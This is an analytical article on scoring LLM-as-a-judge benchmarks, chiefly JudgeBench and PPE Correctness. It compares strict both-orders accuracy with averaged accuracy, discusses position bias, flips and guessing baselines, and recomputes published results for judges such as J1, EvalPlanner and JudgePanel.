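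Half credit shrinks the leads between close rivals most, because judges flip more often on those pairs, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. Those are also the leads that people most want to measure. If a judge flipped equally often on every pair of models, all leads would shrink by the same factor, which would hardly matter for a ranking.

### Cycles, and rankings that depend on the opponent

A ranking also needs consistent verdicts. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three form a cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline model. They read the judge's preference as a probability and averaged it over both orders, with two runs in each. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles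 on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.4% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three verdicts.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues then separated the instructions on which all three preferences stayed on the same side of 50% after the swap from those on which at least one changed sides. They conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but isn't the only cause. Their counts suggest a stronger link to order than that conclusion implies. Of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 cycles across four sets of three models, 178 occurred on instructions where at least one preference changed sides. This doesn't prove that order caused those 178, because changed preferences and cycles are both more likely when responses are close. Asking the judge to reason first also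 reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, which is further evidence against a simple link between the two.

Compared with using a single random order, averaging over both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences mostly cancelled out to about 50%, where tiny differences decide which response counts as the winner.

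Averaging over both orders works better when whole models are compared. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when they used both orders, and only a few when they used random positions. But the sizes of the win rates still didn't fit a single scale. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo 67%. Against Claude-3-Opus, GPT-4o again won 68%, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72%, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 possible baselines.

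Uneven shrinkage can produce this kind of misfit by itself. Suppose that on decided pairs A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. These figures are consistent under the usual ranking formula, which multiplies odds, because 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1. If the judge flips on 40% of pairs in each of the two close match-ups and 5% in the distant one, the win rates become 65%, 65% and 88%. The formula would now predict about 78% for the third match-up. The 10-point discrepancy comes entirely from the half points given for flips.

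### One verdict at a time

Some users care about the individual verdict, such as when a judge decides which of two drafts to send. If they run the judge once in a random order, average accuracy is the chance that the verdict is right. If their software always puts a certain kind of response first, the average may be far from the accuracy they get, as it was for GPT-5 on images in both orders.

The average also doesn't show whether running a judge again with the responses swapped would catch its mistakes. Two judges can both average 80% when one never flips and is wrong in both orders on 20% of pairs, while the other is right in both orders on 60% and flips on 40%. Swapping exposes all of the second judge's mistakes and none of the first's, so someone who can send doubtful cases to a person should prefer the second judge, even though its C is lower. The two GPT-4 judges on LLMBar differ in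 a similar way, though their averages are less than a point apart. With rules alone, about a quarter of GPT-4's wrong verdicts were on pairs where a swap would have changed the answer, compared with about 7% with the synthesis step.

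## Requiring the correct verdict in both orders

The strict convention gives a judge a point for a pair only if it picks the better response both times. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used it to test whether judges trained on the answers of older models can still evaluate those of newer ones. Their formula for consistent accuracy is

Acc = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[ V̂(x) = V\*(x) and V̂(x̄) = V\*(x̄) ]

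The sum runs over P, the set of pairs. x is a question with its two responses in one order, and x̄ is the same question with the responses swapped. V̂ is the judge's verdict and V\* is the correct one. A verdict is given as the position of the better response, so V\*(x̄) is always the opposite of V\*(x). The bracket equals 1 if both of the judge's verdicts are correct and 0 otherwise, so the result equals C.

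C is also the lowest accuracy that an opponent who knew the judge's verdicts in advance could cause by choosing the order of each pair. The opponent could turn every flip into a mistake, but could not change the result on pairs the judge gets right in both orders.

### How JudgeBench builds and scores its pairs

Singh and colleagues cite *JudgeBench* as a precedent for this kind of scoring. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

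Each of the 350 pairs has one right and one wrong response to the same question. There are 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses, they are similar in style, and the right and wrong ones have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens, or word fragments). Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the grading, to avoid pairs in which the "wrong" response had only a formatting error. One such response had the correct option, I, but gave it as "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII".

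Because the set is small, Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge section from 154 pairs to 770 and ran six models on both versions. Scores changed by up to 4.3 points, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

Every judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Some judges can call a tie, although no pair in the set is one. JudgeBench counts a correct verdict plus a tie as correct. It counts opposite verdicts as wrong, and also two ties, because the judge is then "either guessing or unable to reliably distinguish between responses". Singh and colleagues' prompt doesn't allow ties. If it did, their formula would give no credit for one. The difference can be large, as in this invented set of 100 pairs:

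| The two verdicts | Pairs | Points if both must be right | Points under JudgeBench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Right, tie | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, tie | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, tie | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 60 |

JudgeBench's rule therefore tolerates a moderate order effect. A judge still gets the full point if it picks the better response when that response comes first but calls a tie when it comes second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, counts the same change of verdict as a swap error.

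The tie option also complicates one of JudgeBench's comparisons. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt that forces a choice and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question first and also allows ties. Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to the better prompt. They may be right, but some of the 5.7 points could come from pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly in one order and called a tie in the other.

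### What a judge would score by guessing

Under the averaging rule, any judge that cannot tell which response is better has an expected score of 50%. *JudgeSense* (2026), which scores each item separately in both orders, gives the example of a judge that always answers "A" and gets exactly half right. Under the strict rule, the expected score depends on how the judge guesses.

| How the judge guesses | Average accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
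|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks slot 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Gives each response a random score and picks the higher | 50% | 50% |

A judge that flips a coin for each order picks the better response both times in a quarter of cases. A judge that gives each response a random score, and keeps that score after the swap, is right in both orders half the time, because the same response wins in each order and has a 50% chance of being the better one. A judge that always picked the longer response would probably also get about 50% on JudgeBench, since length barely predicts which response is right there.

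All three guessers are wrong in both orders as often as they are right in both, and this is the general sign of a judge with no information. Rearranging the earlier formula for W, with a again as the average accuracy, gives

C − W = 2a − 1

so average accuracy is above 50% exactly when C is larger than W. C by itself can't show whether a judge knows anything. A score of 30% could come from a judge that is never wrong in both orders and flips on the other 70% of pairs, or from one that is wrong in both orders on 60%. Singh and colleagues' results include a case where this matters. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B scored between 25.7% and 27.1% on their four sets of knowledge questions. That looks like coin-tossing, but a judge with real knowledge and a strong slot preference could get the same score.

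Ties raise the guessing rate at first. Suppose a judge calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either response with equal probability, independently in each order. It is right with probability (1 − t)/2 each time. JudgeBench gives it a point if it is right twice, or right once with a tie in the other order:

((1 − t)/2)² + 2t(1 − t)/2 = (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4

This is 25% when the judge never calls a tie, peaks at one third when it calls a tie a third of the time, and falls to 0% when it always calls a tie. The chance level for consistency also depends on the tie rate. *mimeo* (2026), which tests instructions for AI agents compiled from experts' published work, warns against comparing a judge's agreement with itself to 50% when the judge can call ties. The guesser above agrees with itself with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2, which drops from 50% without ties to 33% at a tie rate of one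 third.

### The "random guess" line in the original results

Tan and colleagues' charts label a line at 50% as random guessing, and their abstract describes GPT-4o as only slightly better than that. They also report that all their fine-tuned judges (models given extra training in judging) fall well below this baseline, except two from the company Skywork. But the right baseline for a pairwise judge that guesses at random each time is 25%, or at most 33% if it can also declare ties. A judge with no information can expect to score 50% at most, and only if it always picks the same response in both orders.

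Tan and colleagues published how often each fine-tuned judge gave each kind of verdict in 700 runs. From these counts, we can calculate the expected score of a judge that drew its verdicts at random in the same proportions. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of verdicts for the first and second slots, and t is the share of ties, the expected score is p₁p₂ + t(p₁ + p₂), assuming that an invalid output earns nothing.

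| Judge | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Tie | Invalid | Expected from guessing | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 45 | 114 | 479 | 62 | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 399 | 229 | 72 | 0 | 27.9% | 25.1% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 344 | 264 | 92 | 0 | 29.9% | 35.7% |
| Auto-J | 289 | 378 | 33 | 0 | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| Skywork 8B | 346 | 354 | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 53.4% |

With 350 pairs, the standard error of these scores is about 2 to 3 points. PandaLM and JudgeLM-7B do no better than guessing, but not clearly worse. JudgeLM-33B scores somewhat above its guessing rate and Auto-J almost 10 points above its own, although both are well under the 50% line. Auto-J's score is therefore no evidence that it does worse than chance, but it doesn't prove that Auto-J recognizes correct answers, since a judge can beat the second-to-last column just by sticking to arbitrary choices.

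In their appendix, Tan and colleagues name contradictory verdicts, ties and invalid outputs as reasons for the low scores. They add that PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they had to cut off the beginnings of long responses. The explanation is sound, but it implies that 50% was the wrong baseline for these judges.

The same line affects how to interpret a second experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. The drop is real and fits the idea that models have trouble judging their own answers. Although 44.8% is below the chart's line, it is far above what independent guessing would give.

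A third comparison is between solving and judging. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions correctly and scored 56.6% as a judge, and Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to verify answers closely tracks its ability to produce them. But the judge had to pick the correct response in both orders to score on a pair, while the solver had to answer each question only once. If GPT-4o never called a tie and changed its choice on 20% of the pairs when the order was swapped, about 67% of its individual verdicts would be right, and judging would look considerably easier than solving.

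### Reward models on the same list

Tan and colleagues also tested five reward models on JudgeBench, and these scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. They conclude that reward models generally outperform pairwise judges and that the best one matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Swapping the responses can't change these reward models' verdicts, so they would score 50% by guessing, whereas a pairwise judge is marked wrong on every pair where swapping changes its verdict. This skews the comparison toward reward models, while RewardBench's use of a single random order had skewed it toward pairwise judges.

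In the programming section, a score of 50% means different things for reward models and pairwise judges. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, which is what random scores would produce. Llama-3.1-405B, as a pairwise judge, also scored 50%, but it was credited with 21 of the 42 pairs, about twice as many as random guessing in both orders would get.

Skywork's two pairwise judges allow a cleaner comparison because they produced no ties or invalid outputs, and Tan and colleagues report how often each judge gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders. Subtracting that rate and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 100% gives the share judged wrongly in both.

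| Model | C | W | F | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, pairwise judge | 53.4% | 27.7% | 18.9% | 62.9% |
| Skywork 8B, reward model | 62.3% | 37.7% | 0% | 62.3% |
| Skywork 70B, pairwise judge | 57.4% | 24.3% | 18.3% | 66.6% |

Both 8B models are built on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model leads by 8.9 points under the strict rule, but the lead disappears under averaging. The 70B judge trails all five reward models in the published results but beats them all on average accuracy. So whether reward models do better depends on the scoring rule, at least for this family.

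The strict comparison is still fair for some purposes. Someone who needs verdicts that don't depend on order can get them from a reward model in one pass, and 62.3% of them are correct. But the share of pairs judged wrong in both orders is 10 points lower for the pairwise judge, and neither scoring rule shows this difference.

### Where the strict rule picks the less accurate judge

Two invented judges show how much this can matter.

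| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders (C) | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong in both orders (W) | 35% | 10% |
| Flips (F) | 5% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | 62.5% | 70% |
| Decided-pair precision, C / (C + W) | 63% | 83% |

Consistent accuracy ranks X first, but averaging ranks Y first. When Y gives the same verdict in both orders, that verdict is right five times out of six, compared with less than two times out of three for X.

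Y's failures are also easier to find, because swapping the order reveals flips without any labels but can't reveal consistent errors. If Y's user sends the 40 flipped pairs in every 100 to a person who judges them correctly, 90 pairs end up right. If X's user also has 40 pairs checked, they can send the 5 flipped pairs and 35 picked at random from the other 95. On average that corrects about 13 of the 35 consistent errors and leaves 78 pairs right.

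X can still be the better choice. If nobody can check anything and the user discards flipped pairs, X gives 10 more correct verdicts per 100 pairs but also 25 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a correct verdict helps more than two and a half times as much as a wrong one hurts. Decided-pair precision also has a weakness, because a judge that flipped on 99 of 100 pairs and got the last one right would score 100%. It should be reported with C + W, the share of pairs on which the judge decides.

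*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) reports both numbers, as "selective accuracy" and "coverage". Ji and Ding studied AI agents that improve machine-learning code by trying one change after another. Before each costly training run, a judge compares two proposed changes in both orders and predicts which will help more. It abstains if its verdicts conflict. They tested this on 366 pairs of changes with known results and averaged the scores over three judge models. The other shares are calculated from their figures.

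| Successful changes so far | Coverage | Decided-pair precision | C | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 82.8% | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Three or more | 85% | 56.9% | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Three or more, with records of similar attempts | 77% | 83.5% | 64% | 13% | 23% |

As successful changes accumulated, the judges flipped less and were wrong in both orders almost three times as often. Someone who monitored only the flip rate would have thought they were improving. Consistent accuracy fell by about 15 points, less than the 26-point fall in precision, because the drop in flips partly hid the rise in errors. Giving the judges a short list of similar past attempts and their outcomes brought the errors back down and the flips back up.

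A low flip rate can hide errors in strong general models too. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions that come with source documents and reported the share of pairs each judge got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. For OpenAI's o1 these were 55.3% and 68.3%, so it flipped on 13.0% of the pairs and was wrong in both orders on 31.7%. For OffsetBias, a small fine-tuned judge, they were 32.6% and 73.1%, so it flipped on 40.5% and was wrong in both orders on 26.9%. OffsetBias trails o1 by almost 23 points under the strict rule, yet it makes fewer errors that a swap can't catch. Unlike judge Y, though, it also has few consistent successes, and its decided-pair precision is about 55%, against 64% for o1. More than two thirds of o1's failures were consistent errors, so the paper's conclusion that judges tend to be inconsistent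 rather than consistently wrong fits OffsetBias but not o1.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge for JudgeBench that runs both orders and treats a flipped verdict as a warning. The judge then works out its own answer to the question and compares both responses with it. It changes its original verdict based on the order check only if this second pass confirms the same winner.

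### Do contradictory verdicts show guessing?

Defenders of the strict rule reply that a judge that reverses its verdict when two responses are swapped should get no credit, and that half a point would reward luck. JudgeBench's questions have right answers, and swapping the responses doesn't change which one is right, so the judge can't have based both verdicts on correctness. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make this argument most plainly in *J4R*. They plotted the consistency of 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that it fell as the tasks got harder, with very poor results on JudgeBench. They take this as a sign that the judges are guessing at random instead of assessing the responses.

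A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would agree with itself half the time. Of the pairs it guessed on, half would flip, a quarter would be right in both orders and a quarter would be wrong in both. The strict rule therefore reduces the chance that guessing on a pair earns credit from a half to a quarter. Skywork's 8B judge flipped on 66 of the 350 pairs. If coin-tossing caused all of these flips, the judge guessed on 132 pairs and was right in both orders by luck on about 33. It would then have recognized the right response on about 154 pairs, or 44%, instead of the 53% it was credited with. It would also have been wrong in both orders on about 64 pairs for some reason other than luck.

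The verdict counts also suggest that not all flips are random. Every pair without a flip adds one verdict to each slot, so any surplus must come from flips. The 8B judge's flips split almost evenly, with 31 going to slot 1 and 35 to slot 2. The 70B judge's flips split 52 to 12, which a fair coin would produce less than once in a million tries, so that judge leans towards the first response. It may do so because it cannot distinguish the right response from the wrong one, or because it slightly prefers the right one but the pull of the first slot is stronger. A flip therefore shows that any evidence the judge found was too weak to outweigh the order, but not that it found none.

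Xu, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter judge not to change its verdict when the responses swap places. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. For each pair, they sampled 16 judgments in each order and rewarded the correct ones. They computed part of the learning signal over both orders together so that the model would learn to treat the two orders as the same problem. They tested the judge on their own set of 1,483 reasoning pairs and report its consistent accuracy (the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders) and its consistency (the share given the same verdict in both orders). The other figures can be calculated from these two.

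| | C | W | F | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| After training | 45.0% | 35.5% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

Flips fell by 11.9 points, while consistent accuracy rose by 7.4 points and consistent errors by 4.6. If the judge had chosen a response at random for each former flip and kept that choice in both orders, each would have risen by about 6. These are net changes, and training may have altered other verdicts as well, but they fit the view that the judge had little ability to tell which response was better in the pairs on which it flipped. In that sense the reply is mostly right. But acting on it has a drawback. The strict score rose by more than 7 points while average accuracy rose by 1.4, and on balance 4.6% of the pairs moved from errors that a swap would expose to errors that it would not.

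### Different failures with the same score

The strict rule exposes dependence on order very well. Tan and colleagues tested a small model, Mistral-7B, as a judge with the plain prompt, and it picked the first response in 624 of 700 runs. JudgeBench gave it 7.4% under the strict rule. If every verdict was valid, averaging over the two orders would give it between 47% and 54%, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a weak judge that isn't influenced by order.

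With the Arena-Hard prompt, the same model called a tie in 618 of 700 runs and scored 6.6%. The two scores are almost equal, although one judge nearly always favours the same position and the other nearly always calls a tie. One of the Prometheus 2 judges, another fine-tuned family, gave no usable verdict in 246 of its 700 runs. Those failures earn zero, as does a confident mistake repeated in both orders.

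A user would respond to each of these failures differently. They would swap the order to handle a slot preference, change the prompt to fix constant ties, and use a better parser or another model if the output was unusable. For errors that persist in both orders, they would need a judge with more knowledge. A benchmark that computes C already has both verdicts for every pair, so it can separate these failures without further runs by reporting W and F and listing ties and invalid outputs separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* entry in a database of benchmark results lists item-level responses as released. Where such data keep the two orders separate, other researchers can count the failures themselves.

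## How much reported progress depends on the scoring rule

A table that scores judges under one rule can't show whether an improvement would survive under another. Whitehouse and colleagues published enough to check. For their J1 judges and some rivals, they give the accuracy in each order as well as consistent accuracy, on both PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies in the two orders, then

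W = 1 − a₁ − a₂ + C

because adding a₁ and a₂ counts every pair that is right in both orders twice. The pairs that are right in exactly one order make up a₁ + a₂ − 2C.

### Four ways to train one model

The smaller judges all start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced one of them, EvalPlanner, which writes a plan for evaluating the two responses, follows it step by step and then gives its verdict. Its developers trained it with two rounds of direct preference optimization on synthetic data.

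Whitehouse and colleagues reused that data so that they could compare training methods fairly. It has 22,000 pairs, of which 17,000 start from real users' requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems. They trained J1 by reinforcement learning. The judge makes five attempts at each prompt, and training makes the attempts that earn more than the group's average more likely. They tried three variants at the 8B size:

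- **One random order.** The judge sees each pair once, and a correct verdict earns 1.
- **Both orders.** The judge sees each pair in both orders within the same training batch, and each correct verdict earns 1. This is the main J1 recipe.
- **Consistency reward.** The judge earns 1 only if it picks the better response in both orders.

They also trained a 70-billion-parameter J1 with the second recipe, starting from Llama-3.3-70B.

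### On JudgeBench, the order decides the ranking

The averages and W in the table below are calculated from the published figures. W here includes pairs on which the judge gave no usable verdict.

| JudgeBench | First order | Second order | Average | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 42.3% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 38.2% | 62.8% | 50.5% | 30.3% | 29.3% |
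| J1 8B, one random order | 48.3% | 59.4% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 28.9% |
| J1 8B, both orders | 63.1% | 51.4% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.5% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 52.3% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| J1 70B, both orders | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 18.5% |

In the first order, Llama-3.1-8B beats every judge of its size that was meant to improve on it, and it comes within 1.5 points of the 70B J1. In the second order, it is last, 30 points behind the 70B judge, while EvalPlanner rises from last to second among the small judges. A team that ran only the first order would have concluded that all this training made the model worse, while one that ran only the second would have reported gains of 9 to 22 points.

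Which J1 variant scores higher also depends on the order of the responses. The main recipe scores 10.8 points higher than the consistency-reward variant in the first order and 13.2 points lower in the second.

Gaps this wide suggest that, in each order, most of the better responses were in the same position, and that the judges favour different positions. Llama-3.1-8B and EvalPlanner seem to favour opposite ones, even though one started as a copy of the other. Randomising the order of each pair would have cancelled most of this effect, but it would have introduced noise of up to about 1.8 points in each score.

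The small judges' scores are much closer together when averaged, between 50.5% and 58.5%. J1's published gain on JudgeBench is in C, which rose 9.7 points, from 32.3% for Llama-3.1-8B to 42.0% for the main 8B recipe. Average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which could easily be luck on 350 pairs.

### A larger set gives a clearer answer

PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, so the standard error of each share is below half a percentage point. Accuracy is nearly the same in both orders, as expected if the better response is equally likely to come first or second.

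| PPE Correctness | First order | Second order | C | W | Right in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 21.4% | 48.4% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 53.0% | 52.4% | 37.3% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| J1 8B, one random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 39.3% |
| J1 8B, both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 21.5% | 39.4% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 28.8% |
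| J1 70B, both orders | 72.9% | 72.3% | 61.2% | 16.0% | 22.8% |

Under the strict rule, EvalPlanner's score (C) is 7.1 points higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B, the model it started from, but its average accuracy is 1.7 points lower. It is wrong in both orders on 31.9% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for Llama. When it gives the same verdict in both orders, it is right about 54% of the time, compared with about 59% for Llama. On these pairs, training seems to have made the small model more consistent without making it more accurate.

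EvalPlanner deserves more credit on other benchmarks. In single-order accuracy, the 8B version beats Llama-3.1-8B by 83.0% to 69.5% on RewardBench and by 68.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench. A judge can't achieve such gains just by making the same arbitrary choice in both orders, because that leaves its average accuracy unchanged. The 70B version also improved on its starting model on PPE Correctness, from 65.7% to 70.2%.

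J1's consistency reward has a similar effect to EvalPlanner's training, but a milder one. Compared with the main recipe, accuracy in the first order drops from 59.2% to 58.4%, while consistent accuracy rises from 39.1% to 43.9%. A benchmark that shows each pair once would therefore report a small loss, and a strict benchmark a solid gain. Neither would show that W, the share of pairs judged wrong in both orders, rises from 21.5% to 27.3%. About 10.6% of the pairs stopped being right in only one order, and slightly more than half of them became wrong in both.

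The reward probably explains this. If a judge can't tell which response is better, a reward of one point per correct verdict gives it the same score on average however it guesses. But when it earns a point only for being correct in both orders, it scores highest by picking a response for some irrelevant feature, such as tone, and picking it again after the swap. The reward therefore encourages consistency even when the judge can't tell which response is better. *MJ1* (2026) extends the same reward to judges that evaluate responses about images, where it should create the same incentive.

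Training the judge on both orders did not make it more consistent here. It judged 39.3% of pairs correctly in only one order after training on one random order, and 39.4% after training on both.

The flip rates Whitehouse and colleagues report are never higher than the shares calculated here, and are lower by up to 5 points on PPE Correctness and 10 on JudgeBench. Unusable outputs would explain the gap, because a pair with one correct verdict and one unusable output is right in only one order but isn't a flip. For the judge trained with the consistency reward, the two figures agree to within 0.1 points on both benchmarks, so it probably almost always gives a usable verdict. In that case, some of the other judges' W would be unusable outputs, and the true rise in consistent errors would be larger than 5.8 points.

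### Splitting a gain in two

The relation C = a − F/2, where a is average accuracy and F now includes every pair that is right in only one order, also holds for changes:

change in C = change in a − (change in F) / 2

The first part is a gain in average accuracy. The second is what a judge would gain by settling its former flips with a coin toss and keeping the result in both orders. Here is the split for J1 and EvalPlanner, in percentage points:

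| Comparison | Benchmark | Change in C | From average accuracy | From fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to EvalPlanner 8B | PPE Correctness | +7.1 | −1.7 | +8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to J1 8B | PPE Correctness | +8.9 | +4.4 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to J1 8B | JudgeBench | +9.7 | +2.4 | +7.3 |
| J1 8B to its consistency-reward variant | PPE Correctness | +4.8 | −0.5 | +5.3 |
| J1 8B to J1 70B | PPE Correctness | +22.1 | +13.8 | +8.3 |
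| J1 8B to J1 70B | JudgeBench | +18.0 | +13.5 | +4.5 |

Fewer flips account for about half of J1's gain over Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness and three quarters of its gain on JudgeBench. By contrast, most of the gain from 8B to 70B is in average accuracy, and W falls from 21.5% to 16.0% on PPE Correctness and from 27.5% to 18.5% on JudgeBench. The larger judge is right more often and wrong less often whichever scoring rule is used.

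A gain from fewer flips is still useful to someone who discards contradictory verdicts, but it doesn't show that the judge has become better at telling good responses from bad ones. Reporting C alone makes it look as if it does.

The scoring rule can also influence which judge gets released. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by overall accuracy on RewardBench, where they show each pair once, so consistency did not count. Their main 8B judge is the both-orders version, although the consistency-reward version has a higher C on both PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. The choice may well have been right, because the consistency-reward version also makes more consistent errors, but they could not have known that from single-order accuracy.

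*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) also reports enough to calculate this split. It gives accuracy in a single random order, consistency after the swap, and "Pair Accuracy", which is C. Subtracting Pair Accuracy from consistency gives W.

### When two rules rank judges differently

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on transcripts in which several models evaluate two responses, argue and reach a verdict. The trained judge writes the whole discussion itself. They compared it with other judges on 620 JudgeBench pairs and reported accuracy, consistency and C. W and F can be calculated from consistency and C, so these results can be recomputed too.

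| Judge | Accuracy | C | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1% | 46.9% | 21.9% | 31.1% |
| CompassJudger2 7B | 63.4% | 49.7% | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8% | 54.7% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 67.1% | 53.0% | 19.0% | 28.1% |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5% | 68.0% | 14.6% | 17.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 70B (a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1) beats Skywork-Critic by 1.3 points on accuracy but loses by 1.7 on C. Both gaps amount to about ten pairs, so neither ranking is secure. The difference in W is larger, at about 35 pairs, and favours DeepSeek-R1 70B. Someone who can send contradictory verdicts to a person would do better with DeepSeek-R1 70B, even though it scores lower on C, the strict rule.

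JudgePanel leads under both scoring rules, beating the next-best judge by 7.4 points in accuracy and 13.3 in C. It also has the lowest W and F in the table. The lead looks almost twice as large under the strict rule, but either score would support the claim that JudgePanel is better on these pairs.

On RM-Bench, Qian and colleagues report that their judge has 87.5% accuracy and is right in both orders on 89.5% of pairs. A judge can't be right in both orders more often than it is right in either order alone, so the two figures must come from different runs or different subsets of pairs, or one of them is wrong.

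### One model, several scores

Llama-3.3-70B appears in three of these studies, so its scores help show how much the rule matters. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report a score of 66.4% when the model sees each pair once, while Whitehouse and colleagues report 48.6% when it gets credit only for reaching the right verdict in both orders.

Most of the 18-point gap comes from the scoring rule. Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 25.3% for this model. Subtracting half of that from 66.4% suggests that its C in their setup should be about 54%, so the rule accounts for roughly 13 points. The other 5 could come from the prompts, the handling of ties, unusable outputs or chance variation across the 350 pairs. Qian and colleagues used the same pairs and setup for both scores, and their scores still differ by 16 points.

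Using the same scoring rule isn't enough to make scores from different papers comparable. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found a C of 46.0% for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 48.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Qian and colleagues, who used more pairs and a different prompt, found DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 6 points. Whitehouse and colleagues also capped outputs at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning before it reached a verdict.

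These scores help estimate how much the training added at 70B, which J1's own table leaves open. Consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 48.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 60.0% for J1. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of consistent errors (W) was about 21% and 22% in the other two studies, compared with 18.5% for J1 70B. If those estimates apply to J1's evaluation, the training removed many more flips than consistent errors.

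### At the frontier, the rules nearly agree

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026, and the choice of scoring rule can make little difference to the best judges' scores. The accuracies and flip rates in the table below come from their study. The last two columns are rough estimates, because the accuracies were measured in one response order and the flip rates in separate runs.

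| JudgeBench | Accuracy | Flip rate | Estimated C | Estimated W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 49% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 25.3% | 54% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 18.1% | 66% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 21.9% | 69% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.5% | 88% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 95% | 3% |
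| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95% | 3% |

Scoring by C instead of single-order accuracy lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about one point and GPT-4o-mini's by 19. Gemini leads Llama 3.3 70B by 30 points under single-order accuracy and by about 42 under C. The stricter rule, C, therefore exaggerates the progress, but the progress is not just an artefact of scoring.

The scoring rule still matters in the middle of the table. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less than a point apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 leads by about 6 points in estimated C, while Gemini 2.5 Flash makes fewer consistent errors. Some of these models might score higher with their built-in reasoning turned on.

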